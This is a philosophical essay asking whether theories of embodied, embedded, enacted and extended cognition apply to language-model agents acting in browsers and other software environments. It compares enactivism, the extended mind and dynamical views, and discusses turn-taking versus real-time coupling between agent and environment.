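# How the software environments of AI agents differ from the bodily world that 4E theories describe

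## What 4E theories say about bodies, and what a software agent's world consists of

4E theories are a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science that cognition is embodied, embedded, enacted or extended, and does not happen only inside the head. Their defenders developed them in opposition to the view that everything essential to a cognitive process takes place in the brain, which Newen and Gallagher (2026) call neurocentric in *4E Cognition*. The label dates from academic meetings in 2006 and 2007, but most of the ideas are older. Some writers now apply these theories to software agents. A software agent is a language model that runs in a loop, receiving observations from software, such as a browser, a terminal or a code repository, and issuing actions to it.

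A person reaching for a cup shapes her hand to its width while her arm is still moving. Her back and shoulder adjust to the shifting weight, and if the cup is fuller than it looked, she tightens her grip before thinking about it. If she misses, she spills the coffee. An agent booking a train ticket through a browser receives a picture of the page, or a text list of its buttons and fields. It writes a short piece of text, which another program turns into a click, and then receives an updated picture or list. No limb moves, and nothing that happens feeds or hurts the agent. Still, both the person and the agent act on something outside themselves and use the result to choose their next action. How much this similarity matters depends on what one thinks bodies do for minds.

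### The four Es

Much of the argument about the Es concerns the difference between causing cognition and being part of it. Newen and Gallagher illustrate this difference with a car. A car needs fuel to run but is still a car when the tank is empty, whereas having a motor is part of being a car. Features like the motor are constitutive. Oxygen, like fuel, affects whether the process happens, but it is not considered part of a thought. By the classical standard, a feature is constitutive of a cognitive process only if the process could not occur without it in any possible world.

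Embodied cognition has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, thinking involves the body only through the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement. For example, hearing the verb "kick" activates the area for the foot. In the strong version, the rest of the body also takes part, through its anatomy, posture, movement, gut and emotions. Newen and Gallagher's example is the position of the eyes. Human eyes face forward and their fields overlap across roughly 135 degrees, which gives good depth perception over a wide area. A horse's eyes sit at the sides of its head and overlap across only 65 to 80 degrees, so the horse sees almost all the way round itself but judges depth far less well over most of that field. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson applied the idea to concepts, arguing that a ball-shaped creature that sensed equally in every direction would never form the ideas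 of front and back.

Embedded cognition is the claim that thinking depends causally on surroundings that reduce the mental work required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes an experiment in which children were better at working out a quarter of eight when they could move pie pieces than when they could only look at them. Someone who holds this view can say that the pieces help the children calculate without claiming that the pieces are part of the calculation.

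Extended cognition is the claim that some things outside a person's body are parts of that person's cognition. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook and uses it to look up the address of the Museum of Modern Art. On this view, the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for other people, so it is part of his memory.

Newen and Gallagher define a cognitive phenomenon as enacted if it consists at least partly in the agent's abilities or dispositions to behave. For example, someone who walks around a table sees its outline change with every step, and she has learned how such changes correspond to her movements. Enactive theorists hold that using this skill is part of seeing the table.

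All four claims can apply to one skill, such as a blind person's use of a white cane to find her way. Her brain comes to treat the cane as part of her arm, and she would have to relearn the technique if her arm were shorter. Actively using the cane changes what she can do in a street, and she could not navigate this way without it. Textured paving at crossings makes navigating easier.

### Five theories that disagree about the body

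The 4E labels cover research traditions with different ideas of what a body contributes. These traditions are often grouped together, but a software agent could meet the criteria of one and fail those of another.

James Gibson developed ecological psychology from the 1960s, against the view that the senses deliver too little information and the brain must infer the rest. That view draws support from the fact that endlessly many arrangements of surfaces could produce the same pattern of light on a retina. Gibson's followers answer that nobody perceives with a single retinal image. The pattern changes as an animal moves, while some relations in it stay constant. The edges of a square, for example, transform differently from those of a diamond as one walks towards them. Gibson also held that animals perceive affordances, the possibilities for action that an environment offers to a creature with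 a particular body and skills. A chair, for example, affords sitting to a person. Designers later applied the term to buttons on screens. In Gibson's theory, the body is more than a cause of perception, because the perceptual system is the whole animal in motion and the surroundings supply the information.

In their 2001 sensorimotor theory, Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë argued that perception depends on sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways sensory input changes when the perceiver moves. On this account, seeing is a way of exploring the world with a practical grasp of those regularities. The best-known evidence comes from sensory substitution, in which researchers turned signals from a head-mounted camera into touch on the skin or tongue of a person who had lost their sight. After some hours of practice, the person could recognise the shapes of a table and chairs, though not their colour.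 This worked only if the person controlled the camera's movements. Newen and Gallagher also cite a belt with 30 small motors, of which only the one facing north vibrates. After seven weeks, eight of nine wearers reported a new sense of space.

Nine people's reports are thin evidence, and a neurocentric theorist would expect the brain changes that scans found in belt wearers, since training of any kind changes brains. The camera result is harder to dismiss, because the signals were not enough when the person did not control the camera. But that result could show how people learn to see rather than what seeing is. According to the theory, perception includes the skilled use of a lawful link between movement and sensation. The theory does not specify what the moving thing is made of, so a camera and a patch of skin can stand in for an eye as long as the same rules hold.

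Dynamical cognitive science describes the agent and its environment with the mathematics of change over time. If x is the state of the agent and e the state of the environment, the simplest such description is a pair of equations,

dx/dt = f(x, e) and de/dt = g(e, x),

in which the rate of change of each depends on the present state of both. This is coupling: agent and environment each continuously influence how the other changes. The body is one component of the coupled system, and the mathematics alone does not settle whether that makes it part of cognition. Some dynamical theorists therefore give up the strict line between cause and constitution. They say that loops of mutual causation, if tight enough, are what constitution amounts to.

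Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022), in *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition*, take a similar approach with different mathematics. Their basic object is a transition system, which consists of a set of states X, a set of labels U, and a set T of triples (x₁, u, x₂). Each triple records that u can take the system from x₁ to x₂. In the ticket example, x₁ might be a form without a date, u the act of entering Friday, and x₂ the form with Friday in it. They couple two such systems by an operation akin to a direct product, so that brain, body and environment become inseparable parts of one larger system. They then ask whether an agent's past patterns of sensing and acting reliably determine its future ones, a property they call sufficiency. The model is relevant to software because it covers artificial as well as natural systems and its transitions go in discrete steps. None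 of its five starting principles, which concern embodiment, groundedness, emergence, attunement and perception, requires that the system be alive.

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, who founded enactivism with *The Embodied Mind* in 1991, gave life a much larger role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three strands of enactivism, which are the sensorimotor theory just described, a radical strand that aims to explain cognition without representations, and an autopoietic (self-producing) strand. A bacterium, for example, makes the membrane and the molecules that keep its own chemistry going, and it would fall apart if that activity stopped. Because some conditions sustain it and others would destroy it, its surroundings are good or bad for it, and it responds to them accordingly. Enactivists call this sense-making, and on the autopoietic view there is no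 sharp boundary between sense-making and what people ordinarily call mind. From here on, "enactivism" means this view, that a living being brings forth a meaningful world through its own self-maintaining activity. The living body is then itself part of cognition, and a body that only moved and sensed would not be enough for cognition. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) states that, in this tradition, an agent must individuate itself, thereby set norms for itself, and regulate its coupling with the environment by those norms.

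At the other end, the theory in *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the body no special standing. The body is one of several carriers of cognitive roles, and another carrier could replace it. The paper defends active externalism, the view that the environment helps to drive cognitive processes. Its first example is a Tetris player, who can rotate a falling shape in her imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. If a neural implant did the rotating, most people would call it cognitive, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. Their parity principle holds that what counts as cognitive inside the head should also count as cognitive outside it when it plays the same role. For a resource such as a notebook, they add three requirements: it must be reliably available, its owner must trust its contents more or less automatically,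 and the owner must be able to access those contents easily.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that the argument wrongly infers constitution from causation. They say the notebook may help Otto remember without being part of remembering, just as a crutch helps a leg without being part of it. Under the strict standard for constitution, the objection has some force, since most people remember addresses without a notebook. The extended mind theorist has to make the narrower claim that the notebook is part of Otto's way of remembering. Claims about bodies need the same narrowing, because evidence that human perception partly consists of human bodily movement does not show that every kind of cognition needs a body. Enactivism does make that general claim, but bases it on an account of what living things are, which no experiment with cameras or belts could establish.

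### One cycle of a software agent

A user might ask an agent for the cheapest morning train to Leeds on Friday. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of such a system as a large language model plus a harness. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted so that the model can continue a given text. The harness is the ordinary program around the model, which gathers observations, calls the model, runs its actions and stores its notes.

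The cycle begins with an observation. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions, a record of the steps so far and the current state of the browser, which may come as a screenshot or a structured list of page elements. Software then breaks the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts any image into a numerical form the model can process alongside them. All of this must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text and images the model can take into account at once. De Santis and Rizzi compare the window to short-term memory in *Noosemia* (2025).

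The system then calls the model, which produces one token at a time. The system adds each token to the input before the model produces the next. Some of the output may be reasoning about the task, for example that the date field is still empty. At some point the model writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names an operation and its details, such as typing "Friday" into the date field. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) illustrates this with a weather tool. When the model has completed the expression that names the tool, the system switches from generating text to running the tool. The model itself only produces text, and other software carries out the operation.

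The harness now carries out the operation. In testing, and often in ordinary use, it does so inside a sandbox, an isolated software environment meant to confine the effects of the agent's actions. To buy a real ticket, however, the agent has to reach a payment system outside the sandbox. After the browser responds and the page changes, the harness adds a new observation to the record and calls the model again.

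The model retains nothing from one call to the next, and Van Duijn and colleagues describe language models as memory-less functions. If the agent "remembers" on the fifth step that the user wanted a morning train, that is because the harness has kept that sentence in the input. The weights usually stay the same, so the agent adapts to the railway's website only through what accumulates in its context. A harness can also use feedback to train the model, but booking a ticket doesn't require this. An instance is one running use of a model, with its own context, and many instances can run from the same weights.

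A model can use tools without being an agent in the usual sense. *What Are Tools Anyway?* adopts Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as something that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A model that only calls a calculator arguably neither perceives nor acts on an environment, whereas a model with a browser does both, at least if reading a page counts as perceiving and clicking counts as acting.

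### Whether the loop is a 4E system

De Santis and Rizzi consider agents such as OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 browser agent, which break a goal into steps, act, take in the response and revise the plan. They see this as a "digital enaction (extremely simple today)", arguing that the agent constructs a world of relevance through its dealings with a digital environment, so that meaning arises in the interaction and is not given beforehand. They concede that such agents have a body only within the narrow confines of digital systems, but hold that the cycle of perception, action and adaptation remains intact. De Santis and Rizzi consider the remaining limits technical, not ontological, and think that suitable sensors and effectors could in theory let the same architectures work in the physical world.

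The circle of action and response is real, but it may be too easy to achieve. Benjamin Congdon points out, in a December 2025 essay on embodied cognition and language models, that a thermostat also controls its surroundings through action and responds to the result. If that is enough for enaction, then agents have it, but this proves little. His verdict on enaction is "unclear". The sensors and effectors that De Santis and Rizzi propose as a remedy would give an agent the movement and perception that the sensorimotor theory requires, but not a self-maintaining organisation. The passage they quote from *The Embodied Mind* places sensorimotor capacities in a wider biological, psychological and cultural context, but their argument uses the capacities and leaves out the biology. They acknowledge that their claim about technical limits needs a fuller discussion.

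Congdon is more definite about the other Es. He says agents are "definitely, yes" extended. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps to-do lists much as a person would, and models write to scratch pads and hand difficult calculations to a code interpreter. He gives only a "maybe" on whether agents are embedded, because there is still a clear line between the model and its environment. These answers are an odd pair, since embeddedness is the weaker claim on Newen and Gallagher's definitions. It requires only causal dependence, which an agent with a to-do list plainly has. A clear line between model and environment would, if anything, count against extension. The answer also depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the model alone, the to-do list lies outside it and could be an extension like Otto's notebook. If the agent is the model plus the harness, as in van Duijn and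 colleagues' sum, the list may already be part of the agent.

Congdon denies that language models are embodied, although he is less certain than he used to be. He argues that no part of the physical world constitutes part of a model's cognition, and that even images reach it in the same form as text. He suggests that if language models are embodied in anything, it is a "tokenverse", a linguistic ecosystem. Human bodies shaped human concepts, people wrote those concepts down, and training extracted them from the writing. A model can therefore use "front" and "back" correctly without having a front or a back. Congdon adds that people can change the world that shapes them, whereas a model can't change its training data in the same way, and that its weights don't change while it acts. The point about weights describes how most systems run at present and wouldn't apply to an agent that kept learning.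 Such an agent would still have concepts that originated in other people's bodily experience. That origin fits badly with Weinstein and colleagues' principle of groundedness, which holds that only an organism's own past interactions explain how it now tends to act.

*From Text to Life* (2024), a paper on artificial life and language models, is more willing to apply the four Es to agents. It argues that being situated matters more for 4E cognition than having a tangible body, and that agents can be situated. It counts them as enacted when their representations develop through training on their own interactions, or in a weaker sense when they learn within a context window. The paper also loosely compares sensorimotor coupling to a language model's attention mechanism, which weights some input tokens more heavily than others. The resemblance is very loose, because attention redistributes weight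 over input that has already arrived, while a person who walks round a table changes what they see next. Scrolling a page is a closer parallel for a software agent.

The relevant cognitive system may also be the person together with her tools, rather than the agent alone. According to *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026), which takes an enactive approach, language models remain somewhat like tools, and people incorporate them into their habits as they do other technology. A regular user gets used to being able to turn to the model for certain things. This account fits a conversation with a chatbot better than an agent that works unattended for hours, though even that agent is usually carrying out somebody's request.

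Newen and Gallagher ask whether Sophia, a humanoid robot that they describe as relying on a language model, could be afraid of an aggressive dog. They treat an emotion as a pattern of seven kinds of feature. Sophia could have the behaviour and facial expression of fear, the judgement that the dog is dangerous, and the dog as the object of the emotion. It would lack bodily arousal and conscious feeling, and the social side of fear is hard to assess in a robot. If researchers decided that four of the seven features were enough, Sophia would have fear, perhaps of a new kind without arousal or experience. On this account, a missing body is a gap in the pattern that other features may outweigh, though Newen and Gallagher do not discuss browser agents. An enactivist could not accept counting features in this way, because on the enactivist view nothing is dangerous to Sophia unless it has a life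 to lose.

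## When a difference is principled and when it is an engineering choice

The enactivist objection to Sophia's fear starts from something a theory requires, a life to lose, and points out that the robot has none. Most objections to treating software agents as minds have the same form:

1. Theory T makes feature F necessary for mind or agency.
2. Software settings lack F.
3. So, if T is true, agents in software settings have no mind or agency.

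Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, sets out the case against conscious language models in nearly this way. Anyone making it must name a feature X that the models lack and give reasons to think that a system without X probably isn't conscious. The "probably" makes his version more modest, because X doesn't have to be a strict requirement for consciousness as long as its absence is good evidence against it.

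Premise 2 has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the browsers, terminals and repositories that agents use today lack F. We can check this by examining them, but it supports a conclusion only about today's agents. On the strong reading, no software setting could have F. Defending this requires an argument about what software is. The shortcomings of current agents support only the weak reading, so a writer who concludes from them that no software agent could ever have a mind still needs to argue for the strong one.

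A difference between software and bodily life is principled if a theory requires a feature that no software setting could have. It is contingent if the theory requires a feature that today's settings lack but a future one could have. It is irrelevant if the theory doesn't require the feature at all. Suppose a railway's website doesn't change while an agent decides which train to book. For a theory that requires a constantly changing world, this difference is contingent, since a programmer could write a site that changes on its own schedule. For the extended mind theory it is irrelevant, because Otto's notebook doesn't change on its own either. If a theory requires an organism that makes its own molecules, software's failure to do so is a principled difference, since no program can make molecules.

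A principled difference counts against software agents only if the theory behind it is true. Chalmers considers six features that language models might lack: biology, senses and a body, models of the world and of themselves, recurrent processing (feedback loops inside the system), a global workspace (a central store that shares information between parts of the system), and unified agency. He thinks only the lack of biology looks permanent. He also rejects the view that consciousness needs biology, because he thinks it depends on how neurons or chips are connected rather than on what they are made of.

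Chalmers uses rough figures to show how someone can reason about this without knowing which theory is true. He supposes that each of the six features has a one-in-three chance of being necessary for consciousness. If those chances were independent, a system lacking all six would have a (2/3)⁶, or about 9 per cent, chance of being conscious. If engineers supplied every feature except biology, the chance would rise to two in three. Chalmers says that at least 50 per cent would be reasonable for sophisticated systems of this kind. He warns against taking the numbers seriously, since the requirements are not independent and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Still, the gap between 9 and 67 per cent shows how much can depend on whether a missing feature is contingent. Van Duijn and colleagues judge that developers are already overcoming parts of two of his obstacles.

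### Necessary, helpful, or just how animals do it

Premise 1 is that F is necessary, but the evidence for it often shows only that F helps. Children work out a quarter of eight more easily when they can move pie pieces, but an adult can do it without moving anything. An agent that can't move anything may likewise find some problems harder but still be able to solve them.

It is also easy to mistake the way animals think for the only way to think. Every uncontroversial example of a mind belongs to an animal with a body, so we would find minds and bodies together whether or not minds needed bodies. Bakshi (2026), a lawyer, points out in *What General Intelligence Requires* that human intelligence is the only example of general intelligence available for study, and therefore accepts a feature as a constraint only if any general intelligence would need it. That is the right test, but a single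 example can't show which features pass it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) proposes using human abilities as a guide to where to start looking, not as conditions that every cognitive system must meet. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) similarly holds that explaining human intelligence requires an account of embodiment, but that the general notion of intelligence should leave room for other kinds of body or none.

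A feature can be necessary for a mind without being part of it, as fuel is for a car. If a critic of software agents showed that minds need bodies only in this way, premise 1 would still stand. But petrol is only one way to power a car, so a critic who relies on this causal need also has to show that nothing else could do what the body does.

How narrowly a critic describes F can determine whether a difference looks principled. *Pressing the Flesh* (Clark 2008) discusses O'Regan and Noë's example of seeing a long horizontal line. When the eye looks up from the line, the line's image on the retina changes shape in a way that depends on the retina's curvature. When the eye moves along the line, the stimulation stays the same, as it would for a retina of any shape. Screenshots can't supply the pattern peculiar to curved retinas, so the difference looks principled if F is that pattern. But if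 F is some lawful link between movement and input, an agent that scrolls sideways along a line in a spreadsheet has a simple example of it. Someone could accept Noë's claim that a creature must have a body like ours to perceive as we do, and still think that a creature with a very different body perceives.

### Why the verdict depends on the theory

Clark distinguishes two claims about bodies that writers on embodiment tend to conflate. The first is that the details of human bodies and actions partly constitute some human mental states. If so, a creature with a very different body should have a different mind. The second, which he calls extended functionalism, is that the body is a means of building larger information-processing systems out of brain, body and world, and that the organisation of the larger system is what matters. A different body could then play the same role, and perhaps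 so could something that nobody would ordinarily call a body.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro that if Otto's notebook counts as memory only because of the role it plays, then bodies as such don't matter. This is an odd result for a 4E theory. It means that the lack of a living body is irrelevant to an extended mind theorist, though it may be decisive for an enactivist.

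In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply two theories to language models and get opposite answers about whether they are agents. Under computational representationalism, having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world. For example, someone reads that it will rain, knows that umbrellas keep off rain, and takes an umbrella. A language model can make that inference, so they find it hard to deny the model agency on this view. Under the enactive theory, language models fail the conditions for agency on self-production and norms, and partly fail the condition that an agent be the main source of its interactions with the environment.

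Barandiaran and Almendros call these failures core limitations of the architecture and how it operates, but most of their evidence supports the weak reading of premise 2. People maintain ChatGPT and choose the measure of error that its training reduces, and the model responds when prompted. They acknowledge that agent harnesses already change part of this, because a model that receives its own earlier output becomes more of a source of what happens next. They also allow that self-production need not be chemical, since a person's habits can form a network that sustains itself through the actions it leads to. An enactivist who accepts this can't rule out software by observing that programs have no metabolism, and needs a further argument that no program could have habits that sustain themselves in the relevant way.

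### Separating the environment from the agent

A browser agent and a mouse in a field are different kinds of things in different kinds of surroundings. Varying the agent and the surroundings separately gives four cases.

| | Physical world | Digital setting |
|---|---|---|
| Living creature | A mouse in a field | A mouse or a person in virtual reality |
| Language model | A robot that a language model controls | A language model in a browser |

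Neuroscientists often have a mouse run on a ball in front of a screen showing a corridor that moves with the mouse's steps. The corridor is software, but the mouse still sees it and learns where the reward is. A person in a headset can likewise plan a route through a virtual building. A digital environment therefore doesn't by itself rule out cognition. The objection that an agent's world is "only a simulation" isn't enough, because it would apply to the mouse as well.

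One reply is that the mouse and the person bring living bodies with them. The person's inner ear registers gravity and her neck gets tired under the headset. The mouse is thirsty, and its reward is usually real water. On the enactivist view, the corridor matters to the mouse only because of a need that exists outside the simulation. I think this reply is correct. Virtual reality still shows that a creature with a mind can use that mind in a digital setting, but not that such a setting could support a mind in something without a living body.

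Chalmers makes the stronger claim that virtual bodies can help support cognition just as physical bodies do. Evidence from people in headsets can't establish this, because they have a physical body as well as a virtual one. Virtual reality is also a favourable case for the claim, since its designers make sure the view turns when the head turns. A person booking a train ticket on an ordinary website is in a setting much closer to an AI agent's. She can still think about her journey there, but she learned what a train is by riding on trains.

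Using a language model to control a robot reverses the experiment by keeping the model and changing its surroundings. This offers a way to tell whether a feature is missing from the agent or from its setting. A robot has a camera that moves with it through a world that keeps changing while the model computes. If the browser agent falls short of a theory's requirements because it lacks these, the problem is its setting. Motors and a battery don't make the robot produce or repair itself, so if a theory requires that, the problem is the agent, and moving it out of the browser won't help. Barandiaran and Almendros think such robots bring AI closer to embodied and situated approaches, but consider it too early to judge their success.

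Some features don't fit this division neatly. Van Duijn and colleagues report a view on which the important part of embodiment is a model of how a system's output affects its input, which helps the system tell changes it caused from changes the world caused. Suppose the fare rises just after an agent selects Friday. The agent may have chosen a more expensive day, or the railway may have just raised its prices. Only a system that can tell such cases apart would meet this requirement, whether it is an agent in a browser or a robot in a kitchen.

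### An argument that intelligence needs no body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) deny premise 1 for intelligence. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as the process by which symbols get their meaning through consistent causal links to things outside the symbols. They count anything as intelligent if it has four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They chose these properties by examining five published definitions of intelligence, such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and arguing that an agent with all four properties would satisfy all five definitions.

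Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment, after considering four of its properties. They argue that motivation requires ranking some states above others, and that the ranking has to come from something outside the symbols. Prediction doesn't need grounding, since language models predict text from its statistical structure. To understand causes, an agent must act in an environment with consistent rules and see what changes, but that environment can be digital. Learning from experience requires a way to value states and a way to reach better ones, but not a body, since programs have learned chess and Go by trial and error.

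Even if this argument shows that no single property requires a body, having all four together could still require one. The evidence comes from separate systems, and a program that masters Go doesn't show that one agent could combine its kind of learning with the other three properties. The argument needs an example of a single bodiless agent that has all four.

In their imagined case, a language model runs on a server, browses the internet, keeps files as its memory, and writes code to make its own tools. A cooperative human sets its goals, answers its questions and carries out its requests, but all the ideas must come from the agent. Its task is to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It might sell code fixes or small programs, compare what it earns from each line of work, and expand the most profitable one. The human transfers money, verifies her identity when a site requires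 it, and completes tests meant to keep bots out.

In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Oren Etzioni argued that operating systems and databases are real environments, and that AI research doesn't have to be based on robots. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) described a working software robot that acted by transferring files and sending mail, and used early internet search services as its sensors. Etzioni's claim was about how to do research, so it was easier to defend than a claim about what intelligence requires.

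Ma and Narayanan's imagined agent does not fully support their argument. They say it could match the human on arbitrarily complex tasks "if implemented optimally", which assumes much of what the example is meant to show. The agent also uses the human's body, bank account and legal identity. An extended mind theorist might treat the two as one system, which would be embodied. Ma and Narayanan could answer that the human only follows instructions and that a cleverer design would need her less. This seems right for passing bot tests, but she also supplies the goal. They accept this because, on their definition, an uncaring algorithm that does as it is told can be intelligent. An enactivist can accept this too and still deny that the algorithm is an agent with its own norms.

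The two sides come closer to a real disagreement over survival. Ma and Narayanan reply to theories that tie intelligence to staying alive by arguing that survival is just a difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing world. A hard enough goal in a rich enough digital environment could then require as much intelligence. This reply is reasonable given their definition of intelligence. But an organism that dies can no longer have goals, while a program that loses at chess can play again. Enactivists base their account of norms on this difference, which the reply leaves out by treating survival as one more goal.

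Defining embodiment as presence in physical space is also too broad, because it includes stones, and no 4E theorist thinks that stones have what minds need. 4E theories require a body that moves and senses, or one that maintains itself, so showing that intelligence doesn't need spatial presence does little to refute their claims about bodies.

*On Bots and Bacteria*, by Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues, defines embodiment in a way that software could satisfy. A system X is embodied in an environment E if, whenever both exist, some possible states of each can disturb the state of the other. The paper describes a program called Phenomorph that responds to web pages in imitation of a bacterium responding to food, with keywords as the nutrients. A bacterium either "runs", swimming straight, or "tumbles", turning at random. Phenomorph does both by following links, and it is more likely to run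 when a page contains the keywords and to tumble when it doesn't. In early trials it responded in various ways to what it met, but couldn't yet track information as a bacterium tracks sugar. It is also doubtful how much a program that only follows links disturbs the web.

Ma and Narayanan's agent sells things and changes files, so it is embodied under Quick and colleagues' definition. Since Ma and Narayanan say that understanding cause and effect requires interaction, intelligence would then require embodiment after all, even though nothing about the agent has changed. Clark similarly speculates that a body is whatever plays a certain role in a functional organisation. Such broad definitions have the drawback of making embodiment easy to achieve, and Quick and colleagues themselves note that being embodied doesn't guarantee any interesting interaction. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other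 definitions could lead to other conclusions.

A footnote to the money-making example assumes that computation and energy are so abundant that running the model costs essentially nothing. This doesn't affect the claim about spatial presence, since free electricity doesn't give an agent a body. But it weakens the example as an answer to enactivism, because it removes the one feature that resembles having to make a living. If running the model cost money, an agent that earned too little might have to stop, so its success would affect whether it continued.

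They respond differently to the objection that digital environments carry too little information. They accept the shortfall but call it "a practical constraint, not a theoretical one", appealing among other things to the sampling theorem, which gives the conditions under which samples can capture a continuous signal without loss. In the terms used above, they judge the difference contingent. Yet they also expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because consistent simulated environments are hard to build, and they concede that bodily experience may be the only tractable way to acquire physical intuition. If intelligence did require physical intuition, their argument would rule out a principled difference without establishing a contingent one, because an environment that is possible in theory may still be beyond what anyone could build. They think intelligence doesn't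 require it, so this problem with the argument doesn't affect their own position.

One objection is that computers are physical things, so every program is already embodied. A reply is that computers are Turing machines, and the same program gives the same result on any hardware. The result is the same, but the time it takes depends on the hardware. If a railway's website waits, a slow computer and a fast one can book the same seat. If other passengers are buying tickets meanwhile, the seat may be gone before the slow one can book it.

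## Taking turns with a world that waits

A browser agent can spend twenty seconds deciding which train to book, because the page usually doesn't change until the agent clicks. A cyclist who took that long to decide which way to lean would fall. The main reason for thinking that this difference bears on what a mind is comes from dynamical cognitive science, which describes cognition in terms of coupling between agent and environment. A loop in which the two take turns doesn't look like coupling of that kind.

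### The steam governor

Tim van Gelder made the argument famous in a 1995 article, *What might cognition be, if not computation?*, whose main example is a steam engine. An engine in a cotton mill should run at a steady speed even though the steam pressure varies and workers connect and disconnect machines. A computational device could control the engine by measuring the speed of the flywheel and comparing it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the throttle valve, move it, and start again. Each step begins when the previous one has finished, and the device needs something inside it, such as a number, that stands for the engine's speed.

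James Watt's governor does the same job without any steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. As the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Centrifugal Governor* page describes, faster rotation moves the balls outwards, and the arms work a lever that controls the throttle valve. A faster engine therefore closes the valve a little, which slows the engine, which lowers the arms again. Van Gelder wrote the movement of the arms as

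d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

Here θ is the angle of the arms, ω the speed of the engine, n a gearing constant, g the acceleration of gravity, l the length of the arms and r a measure of friction at the hinges. The engine's speed appears in this equation, and the arm angle appears in the equation for the engine, because the angle sets the valve. Each is changing the other at every instant, so the governor doesn't measure first and then act.

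Van Gelder argued, in Tonneau's summary, that the governor has no representations and that cognition is more like the governor than like a digital computer. The claim about representations is open to doubt, because the arms rise when the engine speeds up and the valve moves according to their height, so the arms do much of what a speedometer and its reader do. Van Gelder answered that the arms' angle corresponds to the engine's speed only when the engine has settled, and that the equations describe the relation better than the word "represents" does. His point about timing holds either way. The computational device would carry out its steps in the same order whether each took a second or a day, but after a day the mill would have stopped or the engine would have wrecked itself.

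Andy Clark calls the relation between governor and engine continuous reciprocal causation, in which two systems continuously affect each other at the same time. Two people dancing together, for example, each lean and step in response to the other without waiting for the other to finish. Their movements are hard to sort into input and output, so the dance is hard to explain by studying one dancer alone. Clark concluded that such systems are harder to explain part by part, but not that representations are useless.

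None of this yet shows that a mind needs continuous coupling. Van Gelder (1998), in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, summed up his view as the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, and defended it as "an open empirical hypothesis". Such a hypothesis could be true of every animal without ruling out a mind that worked differently. Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, replied that a full account of cognition will need both computational and dynamical notions, and that the important problem is how information-processing structures emerge in complex dynamical systems. If she is right, finding that a software agent works in steps doesn't settle much, and one has to ask what the steps prevent it from doing.

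### Four features that go by one name

People use "turn-taking" for at least four features of software agents, and everyday cases show that they can occur separately.

- The agent updates in discrete steps. A digital thermostat may read the temperature once a minute, although the room never stops warming or cooling.
- The agent responds after a delay. Someone in a shower with a long pipe turns the tap and goes on feeling cold water for several seconds, although she feels the water the whole time and could move her hand at any moment.
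- The world waits. A crossword stays as it is for as long as the solver thinks, even if she gets hungry over it.
- The agent can't perceive while it acts or thinks. A person holding down the button on a walkie-talkie can't hear what anyone else transmits.

The agent booking a train usually has all four. The model produces one token after another, its reply takes seconds or minutes, the page stands still, and nothing new reaches the model until the harness calls it again (so it can miss a message that appears and vanishes between two screenshots). In the notation of coupling, where x is the agent's state and e is the environment's, de/dt is zero while the model reasons, and x stays fixed while the page loads. The agent and the page therefore affect each other only in turn, unlike Clark's dancers, who affect each other at the same time. This difference comes mostly from the waiting page and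 the model's lack of new observations, and a programmer can change both without making the model's updates continuous.

### Waiting depends on the clock

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) write the synchronous and real-time loops between agent and environment as short programs. Both programs compute the environment's next state from its present state and an action, s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t)). In the synchronous loop, the program can't apply T until the model has chosen an action, so the environment stays unchanged in the meantime. The real-time program applies T on the environment's own schedule, whether or not the model has finished.

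| | Synchronous loop | Real-time loop |
|---|---|---|
| What the model has to go on | The record so far | The record so far |
| Time to reason before the next change | As long as the model needs | One update interval |
| Action that takes effect | The one the model chose | The one the model chose if it is ready, otherwise a null action |
| When the environment changes | After the model has chosen | At the end of every interval |

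The update interval is the time between successive changes in the environment. A shorter interval puts the agent under more time pressure. A null action, in which the agent contributes nothing, can still have serious consequences. In the game Snake, the snake keeps going straight when it receives no instruction, so it may be heading for a wall while the agent is still thinking.

Suppose a railway changes its fares every hour, and an agent looks just after a change and needs thirty seconds to choose. Its action is always ready before the next change, so the null action never occurs, and the agent and the website go through the same sequence of states as in the synchronous loop. Schneider and colleagues note that any real-time loop becomes synchronous in this way if the interval is long enough. Whether a world waits therefore depends on how its interval compares with the agent's thinking time.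 The same website doesn't wait for a passenger who goes to lunch with the form half filled in, or for an agent scheduled to run once a day, because the fares change in the meantime.

Whoever controls the software can remove this contingent difference by shortening the interval, but nobody can do the same with a busy road. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their training method depends on controlling the interval and that this isn't possible in the physical world. People use partial substitutes, such as teaching a learner to drive in an empty car park, but they can't pause the car mid-skid to think.

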